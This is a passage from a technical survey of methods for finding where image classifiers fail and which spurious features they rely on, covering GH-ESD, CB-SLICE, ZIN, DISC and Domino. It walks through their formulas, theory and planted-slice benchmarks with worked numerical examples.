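Without such records, LADDER depends on text that mentions the feature. When Ghosh and colleagues used descriptions written by other models, the results were comparable for ordinary photographs, but for chest X-rays they were worse than with real radiology reports. They acknowledge that, as with Domino, biases in the outside models could affect the results.

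### Hypotheses about single objects: GH-ESD

An object detector may find nine cars in a photograph and miss a tenth that is behind a tree. Describing the whole photograph doesn't show which car the detector missed or why, so *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) usually examines objects one at a time. It can examine a correctly detected object, a missed object, a false detection or a region where the predicted outline is wrong.

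The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model reads a description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. Because the hypotheses are sentences, they can express relations. For example, "bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies what is hiding the bicycle, which the separate tags "bicycle", "occluded" and "person" do not.

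To test a hypothesis, GH-ESD gives the vision-language model an image, an object's location and the hypothesis, and prompts it for a yes or no. It uses the model's raw scores for the two answers, z_yes and z_no, to calculate a matching score:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c increases. GH-ESD sorts the objects with c above 0.5, moves a window along them, and fits a line relating errors to c in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test supported hypotheses about suitcases that won't close and dumpsters that look like trucks, but not about very distant cars, for which the trend was inconsistent.

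However, a single steep line is weak evidence of a general trend, especially if a window can contain as few as five objects. If five objects have matching scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector fails only on the two with the highest scores, the slope is 30, even if the errors show no trend anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about as well as the original test and remained stable when they corrected for testing many hypotheses, which is also a problem in HiBug2's search.

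GH-ESD also produces a shorter list for a person to check. On the same detection data, it returned 102 slices and HiBug2 returned 3,666.

### Intervening on concepts: CB-SLICE

HiBug2, LADDER and GH-ESD look for attributes that accompany errors. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows a more direct test because it predicts from named concepts. Its concept encoder turns an image into a probability for each concept, such as "lake" or "medium size", and its label predictor uses only these probabilities to choose a label. In a *concept intervention*, a user changes one of the probabilities and sees how the label changes.

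Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use interventions to explain errors in three steps. They begin with the held-out images that the model misclassifies and look for the concepts with the most influence on its predictions. If c_i is the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ is the model's probabilities for the labels, the score of the concept on one image is

T_i = (1 − c_i) × D(ŷ with c_i set to 0, ŷ) + c_i × D(ŷ with c_i set to 1, ŷ)

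D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and larger the more they differ. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the labels.

Suppose the model gives a landbird a 90% probability of being a waterbird and gives "lake" a probability of 0.8. Setting "lake" to 0 lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, for a divergence of 1.03. Setting it to 1 raises the waterbird probability to 95%, for a divergence of 0.02. The score is 0.2 × 1.03 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.22.

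CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. The formula gives little weight to changes to which the encoder assigns a low probability. If the encoder gave the lake a probability of 99%, the score would be only about 0.01. A concept can therefore score low when the encoder predicts it wrongly with high confidence, even if correcting it would correct the label.

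The second step is to cluster the misclassified images by their predictions for the selected concepts. CB-SLICE first converts each probability to a *logit*, log(c/(1 − c)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model by minimising

L_GMM + λ × (L_true + L_pred)

L_GMM is low when the clusters fit the logits well. L_true and L_pred are low when slice membership accurately indicates an image's true and predicted concepts. Together, these two terms encourage slices in which the encoder makes the same mistakes, such as predicting that small birds are medium-sized. Domino uses true and predicted class labels for a similar purpose. But because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, its slices don't show how many similar images the model gets right.

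The last step ranks the concepts that define each slice. CB-SLICE again sets a concept to 0 and to 1, but now measures how much this changes the image's probabilities of belonging to each slice:

the expected value of D(slice probabilities with c_i set to v, original slice probabilities)

Here v is 1 with probability c_i and 0 otherwise. CB-SLICE averages this quantity over the slice and reports the top concepts as keywords, with the model's prediction of whether each is present. Comparing these predictions with the concept labels shows which predictions are correct. A high rank means that a concept helps define the slice, but only the first step tests whether the concept affects the label.

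The keywords can show which part of the model is at fault. In one test, Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. One slice contained images in which the encoder misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model predicted a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the encoder correctly read both digits as 1, but the model still got the sum wrong. In training, 90% of the images with two 1s were red, and this slice contained images that weren't. The first fault calls for more varied 3s in the training data, and the second for more images of two 1s that aren't red.

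### Which explanations are faithful

Konforti and colleagues argue that descriptions from an outside model may not reflect what the classifier used. An accurate caption can describe the failing images without identifying the cause of the errors. For one slice of misclassified women in celebrity portraits, they compared CB-SLICE's keywords with those from Domino and Bias-to-Text, a method that extracts keywords from captions. Domino's keywords included "man" and Bias-to-Text's included "native", and neither helps a developer find the cause. But Konforti and colleagues support their criticism with selected examples and don't measure how often outside descriptions are misleading. They also used Domino to describe slices that CB-SLICE had found, rather than slices Domino had found itself.

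The methods differ in how much they rely on the model being examined and how much on other sources. All of them need labelled held-out data.

| Method | Information from the examined model | Outside models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Predictions | CLIP | A list of phrases |
| RaVL | Embeddings and class scores for images and regions | None, unless a program proposes the regions | Candidate regions |
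| HiBug2 | Predictions | GPT | A description of the task |
| LADDER | Embeddings and predictions | A CLIP-like model and a language model | Captions, reports or records |
| GH-ESD | Predictions for each object | A language model and a vision-language model | The true location of each object |
| CB-SLICE | Predicted concepts and responses to interventions | None, if people label the concepts | Concept labels and a concept bottleneck model |

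CB-SLICE needs extensive concept labels. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used labels for 112 bird-part concepts as well as the background. In all four of their datasets, the planted spurious feature was among the labelled concepts, so a developer could measure accuracy on each combination of labels directly, as HiBug2 does with its tags. In the cat-and-dog task, most of the concept labels came from an automatic procedure that uses a language model and CLIP, so CB-SLICE doesn't always avoid outside models.

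CB-SLICE also can't examine an ordinary network, whereas Domino needs only a network's predictions. Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network. However, the explanations would then apply to the new model, which may make different mistakes.

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model explain only how the model gets from concepts to a label. The encoder that predicts those concepts may rely on shortcuts, like any other network. In Waterbirds, CB-SLICE attributed one slice of misclassified landbirds mainly to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized are waterbirds, and most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so the encoder could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. CB-SLICE would then correctly trace the error to the size prediction but miss the background's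 effect on that prediction. Pasting the same birds onto land and checking whether the encoder still predicts "medium size" would test this.

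## What theory says each approach can and cannot detect

Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of the coloured digits with the same pooled training data but opposite right answers. Every method that infers environments faces this problem. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can identify *invariant* features, those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, using only inputs and labels pooled from several environments. A method also needs an assumption about the data or further information.

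### Two explanations of the same data

Their example has two environments of equal size and a label with two values. It also has two features, shape and colour, each of which either matches the label or doesn't.

| Features that match the label | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%. Two quite different processes produce exactly these shares:

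- Shape determines the label, except that chance flips 25% of the labels. Colour then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, except that chance flips 15% of the labels. Shape then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Under both processes, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the examples, and the other rows are also the same. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must give the same answer for both processes, so it fails on at least one. If someone marks the environments, the algorithm can identify the invariant feature, because only that feature matches the label equally often in both environments.

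Lin and colleagues trained networks on digits from two processes, one in which shape was the invariant feature and one in which colour was. EIIL, which infers its environments, scored 67.2% on test data in the shape case and 17.8% in the colour case. IRM, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% in the shape case and 84.7% in the colour case.

The general proof uses the chain rule of probability. Suppose the bird X_v determines the label Y, and the background X_s merely follows the label. The joint distribution of all three still equals

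P(X_s) × P(Y | X_s) × P(X_v | Y, X_s)

In this world, the background comes first, the label depends on the background, and the bird depends on both. The images and labels alone don't rule this out, although nobody believes that a lake turns a bird into a waterbird. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar example for graph data. An assumption about which correlations are stronger would resolve the ambiguity, but nobody can verify that assumption without making others.

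Methods that find good environments therefore depend on their assumptions. According to Lin and colleagues, EIIL and JTT assume that the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature. DISC assumes that spurious concepts vary more than causal ones between clusters of the same class.

### Information that restores the answer

Many datasets record something about each example besides its label, such as when or where someone took the photograph. Lin and colleagues call this extra information Z, and their method, ZIN, divides the data into environments using Z alone. It looks for the division that maximises

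the sum over environments of (loss of the shared classifier − loss of the best classifier for that environment)

while the model selects features that keep both this penalty and its ordinary loss low. If the model uses colour and the link between colour and label differs between environments, a separate classifier for each environment does better than a shared one, and the penalty is positive.

Lin and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, ZIN identifies the causal features if two conditions hold, and that it fails if either is violated:

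- No division based on Z changes how well the causal features predict the label.
- For every spurious feature, at least one division based on Z does change how well it predicts the label.

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains about the label once the features are known. In the process where shape determines the label, knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty, and knowing both the colour and the environment leaves 0.595. Knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits with or without the environment. Only the difference of about 0.014 bits for colour identifies it as spurious, so the penalty needs a large weight.

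Lin and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when Z is unsuitable. Each example had a position on a map, and the strength of the spurious link varied with only one of the two coordinates. They compared the lowest accuracy across four test environments, which was 16.6% for ERM.

| Information used to divide the data | Lowest test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| The coordinate along which the link changed | 77.2% |
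| The other coordinate | 16.8% |
| The input features | 26.0% |
| The input features and the label | 58.9% |

The uninformative coordinate violates the condition on spurious features, because no division along it changes the link between those features and the label. Using the label to divide the data violates the condition on causal features. A program that knows the labels could put all the cats in one environment and all the dogs in another, and the environment would then predict the label better than any feature of the animal. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL has the same flaw, because it can assign each training example to an environment individually.

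DISC's clusters also depend on the labels, but this doesn't mean DISC must fail. The proof concerns a method that searches for the division with the largest penalty. DISC doesn't run that search, and it puts examples of every class in each environment.

Z should be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, and this condition can be hard to meet. Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits where smiling correlated with gender. Dividing the data using seven other recorded attributes as Z raised the lowest test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which a smile can produce, so the data probably did not fully meet the condition, even though the method helped.

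Real environments can also be too few or too similar. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two possible sets of invariant features, and adding a third showed which was correct. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments differ too little. Its criterion for success requires each spurious component to show up in some difference between environments. Three environments can differ in at most two independent directions, which is few for data like ISIC, which has seven known spurious features. Fewer than seven directions can be enough if the spurious features vary together.

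### DISC's theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DISC converges quickly and makes fewer errors than ERM on test data without the spurious concepts. The proof replaces the deep network with a linear classifier that receives the value of each concept directly and learns by minimising squared error. With y = 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the values are

causal concept j = y × μ_j + noise

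spurious concept = γ + noise

where μ_j is the strength of the causal concept, and γ is 1 if the spurious concept is present in that class and environment and 0 if it isn't. In words, the main assumptions are:

- Each spurious concept appears in only one class, so beds might appear with cats but never with dogs.
- The presence of each spurious concept varies across environments by at least some constant amount.
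- Causal concepts have the same distribution in every environment, and there are many of them, each contributing very little.
- There are far more training images than causal concepts, and the number of spurious concepts is fixed.

The proof begins with the gradients from which DISC calculates concept sensitivity. Suppose "bed" is the only spurious concept, w is its current weight, and m is the part of a typical cat's score that comes from causal concepts. Following the proof's expressions for the gradient among cats, the variances across environments are

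for "bed": (1 − m − w)² × Var(γ)

for causal concept j: w² × μ_j² × Var(γ)

The causal concept has some variance because, where beds are present, the network already gets part of the cat score from them and so has less to learn about ears. If w is 0.5 and a single causal concept has strength 1, its variance is 25% of Var(γ). If there are 100 causal concepts, each with strength 0.1, the variance of each is only 0.25% of Var(γ). The assumption that each causal concept contributes very little therefore keeps its sensitivity close to zero.

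With the causal scores near zero, DISC almost always selects spurious concepts to blend into the other class. Adding beds to the dogs makes "bed" less useful for identifying cats and reduces its weight. In the test data, "bed" contributes only noise, so a smaller weight means fewer errors. The proof gives the error rate as

Φ(−a / √(|μ̂|² + |γ̂|²))

Here μ̂ and γ̂ are the learned weights for the causal and spurious concepts, a measures how well the causal weights separate the classes, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a = 2 and |μ̂| = 1, reducing |γ̂| from 1 to 0.5 lowers the error rate from 7.9% to 3.7%.

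This proof takes the environments as given and doesn't model the clustering that produces them. It assumes that spurious concepts vary between environments, which amounts to assuming that the environments are useful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that detection needs this variation. The theorem therefore describes what DISC can do with good environments, but doesn't show that a Gaussian mixture model will find them. The proof also assumes that the concepts are already well learned, so it doesn't account for errors in the CAVs.

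Waterbirds doesn't satisfy the assumption that each spurious concept appears in only one class, because both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. The theorem also assumes that the test data contains none of the spurious concepts, but the Waterbirds test set contains both backgrounds, and many of its images pair a bird with the background that is rare for it in training.

Two steps of the proof have problems even under its own assumptions. In one, Wu and colleagues set the sensitivity of "bed" equal to Var(γ), leaving out the factor (1 − m − w)². This is correct when all the weights are zero, but if training brings m + w to 0.9, the true value is 1% of Var(γ).

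The comparison with ERM also treats the average of γ over the environments as 0 or 1. If γ varies, its average must lie in between. For a single spurious concept, the proof's formulas give

ERM weight = p / (p² + 1)

DISC weight = (p − c) / (p² + c² + 1)

where p is the average presence of the concept in its own class and c is the amount blended into the other class. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, DISC reduces the weight from 0.4 to 0. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it changes the weight from 0.10 to −0.32, so the network now relies on beds more than before, as evidence for "dog". The theorem's comparison holds in this simple case if c is no more than twice p, but the stated assumptions don't guarantee that.

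### Different inputs and outputs

Eyuboglu and colleagues define what it means for Domino to succeed but don't prove when it will succeed. They assume that the model underperforms on some coherent slices, and that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

| | DISC | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Training images and labels, a concept bank, and a network it can train | Held-out images and labels, the model's predictions, CLIP embeddings and a list of phrases |
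| Clusters | Each class separately, using an ERM network's embeddings and predictions | All classes together, using CLIP embeddings, true labels and predicted labels |
| Scores | The variance of a concept's pull across environments | The gap between a slice's true and predicted labels |
| Returns | Ranked concepts for each class and a retrained network | Ranked slices with descriptions |

DISC can flag a shortcut that hasn't yet caused a mistake, and Domino can find mistakes unrelated to any shortcut. Six cases show where this difference matters. "Stated" marks a conclusion given in the method's own paper, and "derived" marks one that follows from the method's formulas or assumptions.

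| Case | DISC | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Beds in some clusters of cats | Flags "bed" (stated) | Finds a slice if the model makes enough held-out errors (derived) |
| A bed with every cat | Can't tell "bed" from "cat" (stated) | Finds nothing unless the held-out data differs (derived) |
| Beds with 80% of cats in every cluster | Misses "bed" (derived) | Can find cats without beds (derived) |
| Memorised minority examples | Can flag the shortcut early, but its score may later fall misleadingly (derived) | Can find errors on new minority examples (derived) |
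| A rare breed or noisy labels | Finds nothing or flags the wrong concept (derived) | Can find either as a slice (stated) |
| A causal trait found only in some breeds | May wrongly flag it (derived) | Raises no alarm unless the model makes errors (derived) |

The calculations below use the set-up from the earlier example of DISC's scores, where the tendency of "bed" towards "cat" equals the share of cats with beds.

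### Beds that vary, and beds that don't

DISC is designed for cases where a feature's frequency differs between environments. If 90% of the cats in one environment and 10% in the other have beds, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 and the variance is 0.16. Domino needs the network to make mistakes on the held-out data. If that data has 500 cats without beds and the network misses 30% of them, Domino can use those 150 errors.

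When every cat has a bed, the tendency is 1 in both environments, so the variance is 0. DISC might still flag "bed" if beds filled more of the picture in some clusters, but it could flag "ear" for the same reason if some clusters contained more close-ups.

Domino also fails here if the held-out data resembles the training data, because neither set then contains cats without beds. Photographs from another source would violate Eyuboglu and colleagues' assumption about the data, but Domino could still run on them and might reveal the problem by returning a slice of cats on grass.

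The methods differ most when beds appear with 80% of the cats in every cluster. The tendency is then 0.8 in both environments, so the variance is again 0 and DISC misses a strong correlation. Renumbering the clusters doesn't help, because every cat cluster has the same proportion of beds. Domino doesn't need this proportion to vary. Out of 1,000 held-out cats, 200 would have no bed. If the network missed 30% of those and 1% of the others, it would make 60 errors on the cats without beds and 8 on the rest.

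This case arises only when the clusters ignore the beds, perhaps because they separate black cats from white ones. A network that relies heavily on beds is likely to separate cats with beds from cats without them in its embeddings, so DISC's clustering would often avoid the problem. But that depends on the particular network and clustering, and DISC's theorem doesn't prove it.

### Memorised examples and shrinking scores

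Domino examines held-out data, so it can find errors that memorisation hides in the training data, if there are enough of them. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land. A network that gets 60% of them right, the worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured, makes about 53 errors. But the validation set was deliberately built with a larger share of these birds than the training set. With the training set's proportions, a validation set of the same size would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and the network would make about 6 errors on them.

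Besides making DISC's clusters less informative, a problem that FACTS reduces by limiting memorisation, a falling training loss also shrinks DISC's scores.

If the network's probability for the correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.99 on every image, the size of the factor (t − p) in the tendency score falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The scores for "bed" fall from 0.9 to 0.018 and from 0.1 to 0.002, and their variance falls from 0.16 to 0.000064, a 2,500-fold drop. This would happen even if the network still used beds to recognise most cats and had memorised the rest.

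Wu and colleagues interpret low sensitivity at the end of training as a sign that spurious concepts no longer affect the model. That may be true in their experiments, where accuracy also improved, but testing the model directly on images of cats without beds would be better evidence than a low sensitivity score.

A uniform drop in the concept sensitivities matters less for DISC's correction, because DISC divides each sensitivity by the total to get its sampling probabilities. If all the scores shrink by the same factor, the probabilities stay the same. DISC also recalculates its scores in every epoch, so it can respond to a shortcut, and record it in the running total, before the network memorises the exceptions.

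### Failures without a shortcut

Suppose 1% of cats belong to a hairless breed that the network often mistakes for dogs. With three clusters per class, the breed might make up 3% of the cats in one cluster and none in the others. A concept found only in this breed would have tendencies of 0.03, 0 and 0, and a variance of 0.0002, so DISC would probably rank it very low. If the breed formed its own cluster, DISC could flag "wrinkled" as spurious and blend wrinkled textures into the dog images. This wouldn't give the network any more hairless cats to learn from.

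Domino can search for this slice directly. Out of 10,000 held-out cats, 100 would belong to the breed, and if the network missed 40 of them, the errors might form a recognisable group. But Domino can't distinguish errors caused by rarity from those caused by noisy labels, because in both cases the prediction differs from the dataset's label.

Noisy labels can cause DISC to flag a valid concept as suspicious. Suppose each of two environments has 100 images labelled "cat" and 100 labelled "dog", but 60 of the "dogs" in one environment are really cats. If every real cat has a position of 4 along the "cat shape" direction and every real dog has a position of 0, the tendency of "cat shape" towards the "cat" label is 0.4 in the environment with the wrong labels and 1.0 in the other, a variance of 0.09. DISC would then treat "cat shape" as suspicious and might blend it into images labelled "dog".

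### Causal traits that vary

A causal trait that only some cats have creates the same problem as whiskers that show only in close-ups. If 90% of the cats in one cluster and 10% in another are striped tabbies, "stripes" has tendencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and a variance of 0.16, the same as "bed". Blending stripes into the dogs would discourage the network from using a legitimate clue. The theorem avoids this by assuming that causal concepts have the same distribution in every environment.

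Part of the trouble is that DISC scores concepts separately. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) instead looks for a set of features that is invariant as a whole, and assumes that leaving out a causal feature breaks the invariance. For example, if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs and no dogs have stripes, an animal without stripes is a cat 9% of the time in the environment with many tabbies and 47% of the time in the other, so stripes alone are not invariant. But if the animal's shape is also known and reliably identifies a cat, the difference disappears, so a test of shape and stripes together should not reject them.

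A causal concept can also look unstable when the environments contain different proportions of each class. In the cat-and-dog task, DISC could put the 380 cats with beds and the 145 dogs with benches in one environment, and the 231 cats with sofas and the 367 dogs with bikes in the other, so the environments would be 72% and 39% cats. Even if "cat shape" were equally clear in every cat, its tendencies would be 1.45 and 0.77, with a variance of 0.11. "Bed" would still score higher, at 0.52. Calculating each gradient from equal numbers of cats and dogs would remove the effect.

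If the network classifies both striped and plain cats well, Domino should not return either group as an error slice. If the network relies too much on stripes and misclassifies plain cats, Domino can return the plain cats. The failure would be real, but stripes would not be a spurious feature, and adding more photographs of plain cats would be a better remedy than adding stripes to the dog photographs.

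## Benchmarks with planted slices

In ordinary data, nobody knows in advance which slices a model fails on, so it is hard to tell whether a discovery method has found them. Researchers therefore create a slice on which the model fails, run the method without giving it any information about the slice, and measure how well the method recovers it.

### Scoring the recovery

Eyuboglu and colleagues call each test case a *setting*. It consists of a labelled dataset, a model, and a record of which examples belong to the planted slice. The method receives only the dataset and the model, and it searches the validation data. The researchers then apply the resulting slicing functions to a separate test set and compare the results with the record.

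Their measure is *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Methods usually return several slices, so the score for each true slice comes from the discovered slice that matches it best:

precision-at-10 = the average over true slices i of [ the maximum over discovered slices j of (members of i among the top ten of j) / 10 ]

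Precision-at-10 ignores everything below the tenth example. Konforti and colleagues therefore add a measure of the whole slice, which they call matched ground-truth group frequency (MGF). It measures the *purity* of the matched slice:

purity = the average over true slices i of (members of i in its matched slice) / (size of the matched slice)

Suppose the true slice contains 500 images of cats on leashes. A method returns a slice of 200 images, of which 120 show cats on leashes, including nine of the top ten. The returned slice has a precision-at-10 of 0.9 and a purity of 0.6, but it contains only 24% of the true slice.

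Taking the best match also rewards methods that return more slices. If the true slice makes up 10% of the data, a single random list of ten images scores 0.10 on average. The best of five random lists scores about 0.22, and the best of 25 about 0.32.

### How Domino's settings were built

Eyuboglu and colleagues started from datasets that already had detailed labels. For natural images they used ImageNet and the celebrity portraits of CelebA. For medicine they used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, and 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG) labelled for seizures. They then changed the data to produce one of the three kinds of failing slice:

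- For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave between 1% and 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

To produce a correlation r in a sample of n examples, they calculate how many should have both the label and the attribute:

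r × (n − 1) × s_Y × s_C + n_Y × n_C / n

Here n_Y and n_C are the numbers of examples with the label and with the attribute, and s_Y and s_C are the standard deviations. Take 1,000 X-rays, half with a collapsed lung and half with a chest drain. For a correlation of 0.6, about 400 of the 500 collapsed lungs need a drain, which leaves 100 without one. (The paper's appendix puts the variance where the formula needs the standard deviation. Used that way, the formula would give a correlation of only 0.15 in this example, so anyone who reuses it should correct it.)

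The team trained a new network on each dataset and kept the setting only if the network's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Four-fifths of the settings use natural images and 57% involve a correlation, so these cases weigh most heavily in any overall average.

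A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built another 1,603 settings with simulated models, which don't use the image and draw their predictions at random. The probability that a prediction is correct depends on whether the example is in the planted slice. For natural images, it is 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it. Because the errors outside the slice are scattered at random, the planted slice is probably the only coherent one to find.

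### What Domino recovered

Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, though the percentage depends on the threshold chosen for precision. Domino missed the rest even though the test was favourable, with a slice to find in every setting.

Eyuboglu and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately. With simulated models on natural images, Domino's mixture model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.570 using CLIP embeddings. It scored about 0.48 with embeddings from BiT, which learned from images alone, and still scored about 0.34 with embeddings from an untrained network. The untrained network's embeddings carry little information about what an image shows, but the mixture model also uses the true and predicted labels.

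Embeddings learned from text also helped with medical data. On X-rays with simulated models, a network trained on images and radiology reports scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. On EEG recordings, the scores were 0.697 with reports and 0.532 without. The EEG comparison used only 30 simulated settings, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.605 to 0.784 with reports and 0.459 to 0.608 without).

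CLIP's advantage over BiT disappeared when the natural-image settings used trained networks, which are closer to what a developer would examine. Both still beat the classifier's own embeddings by nearly 15 points. For ordinary photographs, the benchmark supports using a large pretrained network but not the claim that the network must have learned from text, although text is still necessary for describing the slices.

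Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions by checking where Domino ranked the name of the planted slice, or a synonym, among thousands of phrases.

| Kind of slice | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The measurement covers only natural images. The first phrase alone would mislead a developer in more than half the cases, and the right word is missing from the top ten in about half.

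### Correlation slices and the confusion matrix

When every method used the same embeddings, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639 on the rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, about twice as high as GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, the ones that involve spurious features, it scored lower than the confusion-matrix baseline, which does not take the images as input. The baseline also did well on correlation slices in the X-ray and EEG data.

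Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when there is a strong correlation. If the network relies on the spurious attribute, most of its errors fall in the planted slice, so dividing them further by appearance can't add much and may split the slice.

The size of the slices probably also helps the baseline. If half the examples have the label and half have the attribute, a correlation of r puts a share of (1 − r)/2 of each class in the slice. That share falls from 40% to 10% as r rises from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas a rare slice is at most 10% of the class. Suppose a network gets 40% of a slice wrong and 5% of everything else. In a class of 1,000 with 200 examples in the slice, the network makes 80 errors in the slice and 40 elsewhere, so 67% of the examples in that cell of the confusion matrix come from the slice. With only 50 examples in the slice, it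 makes 20 errors there and about 48 elsewhere, and the share falls to 30%.

The classifier's own embeddings also work better on correlation slices than on other slices. On natural images they trailed CLIP by much less on these slices, and on X-rays they were competitive with the embeddings learned from reports. A network that relies on chest drains must represent them, but it need not represent a rare subclass that it has failed to learn.

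Domino's two distinguishing ideas, using embeddings from a separate model and a mixture model that accounts for errors, help least with spurious features. A developer who suspects a single strong shortcut in a two-class task would do well to check the confusion matrix first. The matrix doesn't show what the shortcut is, though, and Domino's top-ranked description is correct slightly more often for correlation slices than for the other types.

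Yu and colleagues later ran four methods on this benchmark's 886 publicly available settings. One was PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method that Plumb and colleagues published in 2023. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

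MCSD, their own method, did best on every kind of slice, but they left out the confusion-matrix baseline, so the table doesn't show whether any of the four methods beats that baseline on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues had originally found that rare slices were generally the hardest, but in the later test Domino did worst on correlation slices. The difference may be because the public settings are only part of the original collection.

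### Several exceptions in each class

The confusion matrix works less well when a class has several kinds of exception. Yenamandra and colleagues tested this with the NICO++ photographs, in which each of six classes has one usual context and five exceptional ones, for a total of 30 planted slices. They compared FACTS, their method of strengthening the shortcut before slicing, with Domino and failure directions. The number after NICO++ is the average percentage of images in a context that belong to its usual class.

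| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++75 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++90 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++95 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Domino and FACTS scored the same on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one failing group per class, and differed only on NICO++.

Failure directions score low because the method returns one ranking per class, and each of the ten leading images can belong to only one of the five planted slices. Even if all ten were exceptions, the average over the five slices would be 0.20. A score of 0.19 therefore means that about 95% of the leading images were exceptions. The method found the exceptions but couldn't sort them by context. When the researchers ranked all the training images instead of the first ten, the method separated exceptions from typical images less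 well than FACTS did, with an average precision of 0.20 compared with 0.31.

Yenamandra and colleagues also took FACTS apart on NICO++95 to see where its advantage came from.

| Information used to form the slices | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label | 0.26 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.38 |
| CLIP embeddings and predicted label | 0.38 |
| Output scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP embeddings and output scores | 0.62 |

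FACTS handles each class separately, so using only the predicted label amounts to grouping examples by confusion-matrix cell, which scored 0.26. Adding the predicted label to CLIP embeddings, roughly as Domino does, was no better than using the embeddings alone. Most of the gain came from the network's full output scores, and adding CLIP embeddings to those raised the result by only 0.04.

The design of NICO++ may favour the output scores. Each context goes with a different class, so a network that relies on context will give a bird by the water a high score for whichever class usually appears there. The six scores can then almost identify the context, even when the network gives the right label. This fits the paper's suggestion that the scores help with exceptions the network classifies correctly. A context that was unusual for one class but not typical of any other would be less evident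 from the scores.

### Scoring the feature instead of the failing images

RaVL searches for the spurious feature itself, so its benchmark tests whether methods can identify the image regions that contain it. Varma and colleagues planted a link between a feature and a class in the data used to fine-tune CLIP models. Some datasets contained digits or clothes with a red rectangle, while others contained ordinary photographs in which, for example, people were usually present when there was a couch. They made 620 datasets and fine-tuned a model on each three times from different random starts.

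A setting counted as valid only if the model had learned the link in all three runs. In each run, the model had to be more than 10 points less accurate on the linked class when the feature was absent, and more than 10 points less accurate on some other class when it was present. Across two versions of CLIP, 654 settings were valid. The reported numbers of valid settings are all multiples of three, so each run seems to count as a setting, which would make 218 combinations of dataset and model out of 1,240. Planting a correlation in the data was usually not enough to make the model depend on it.

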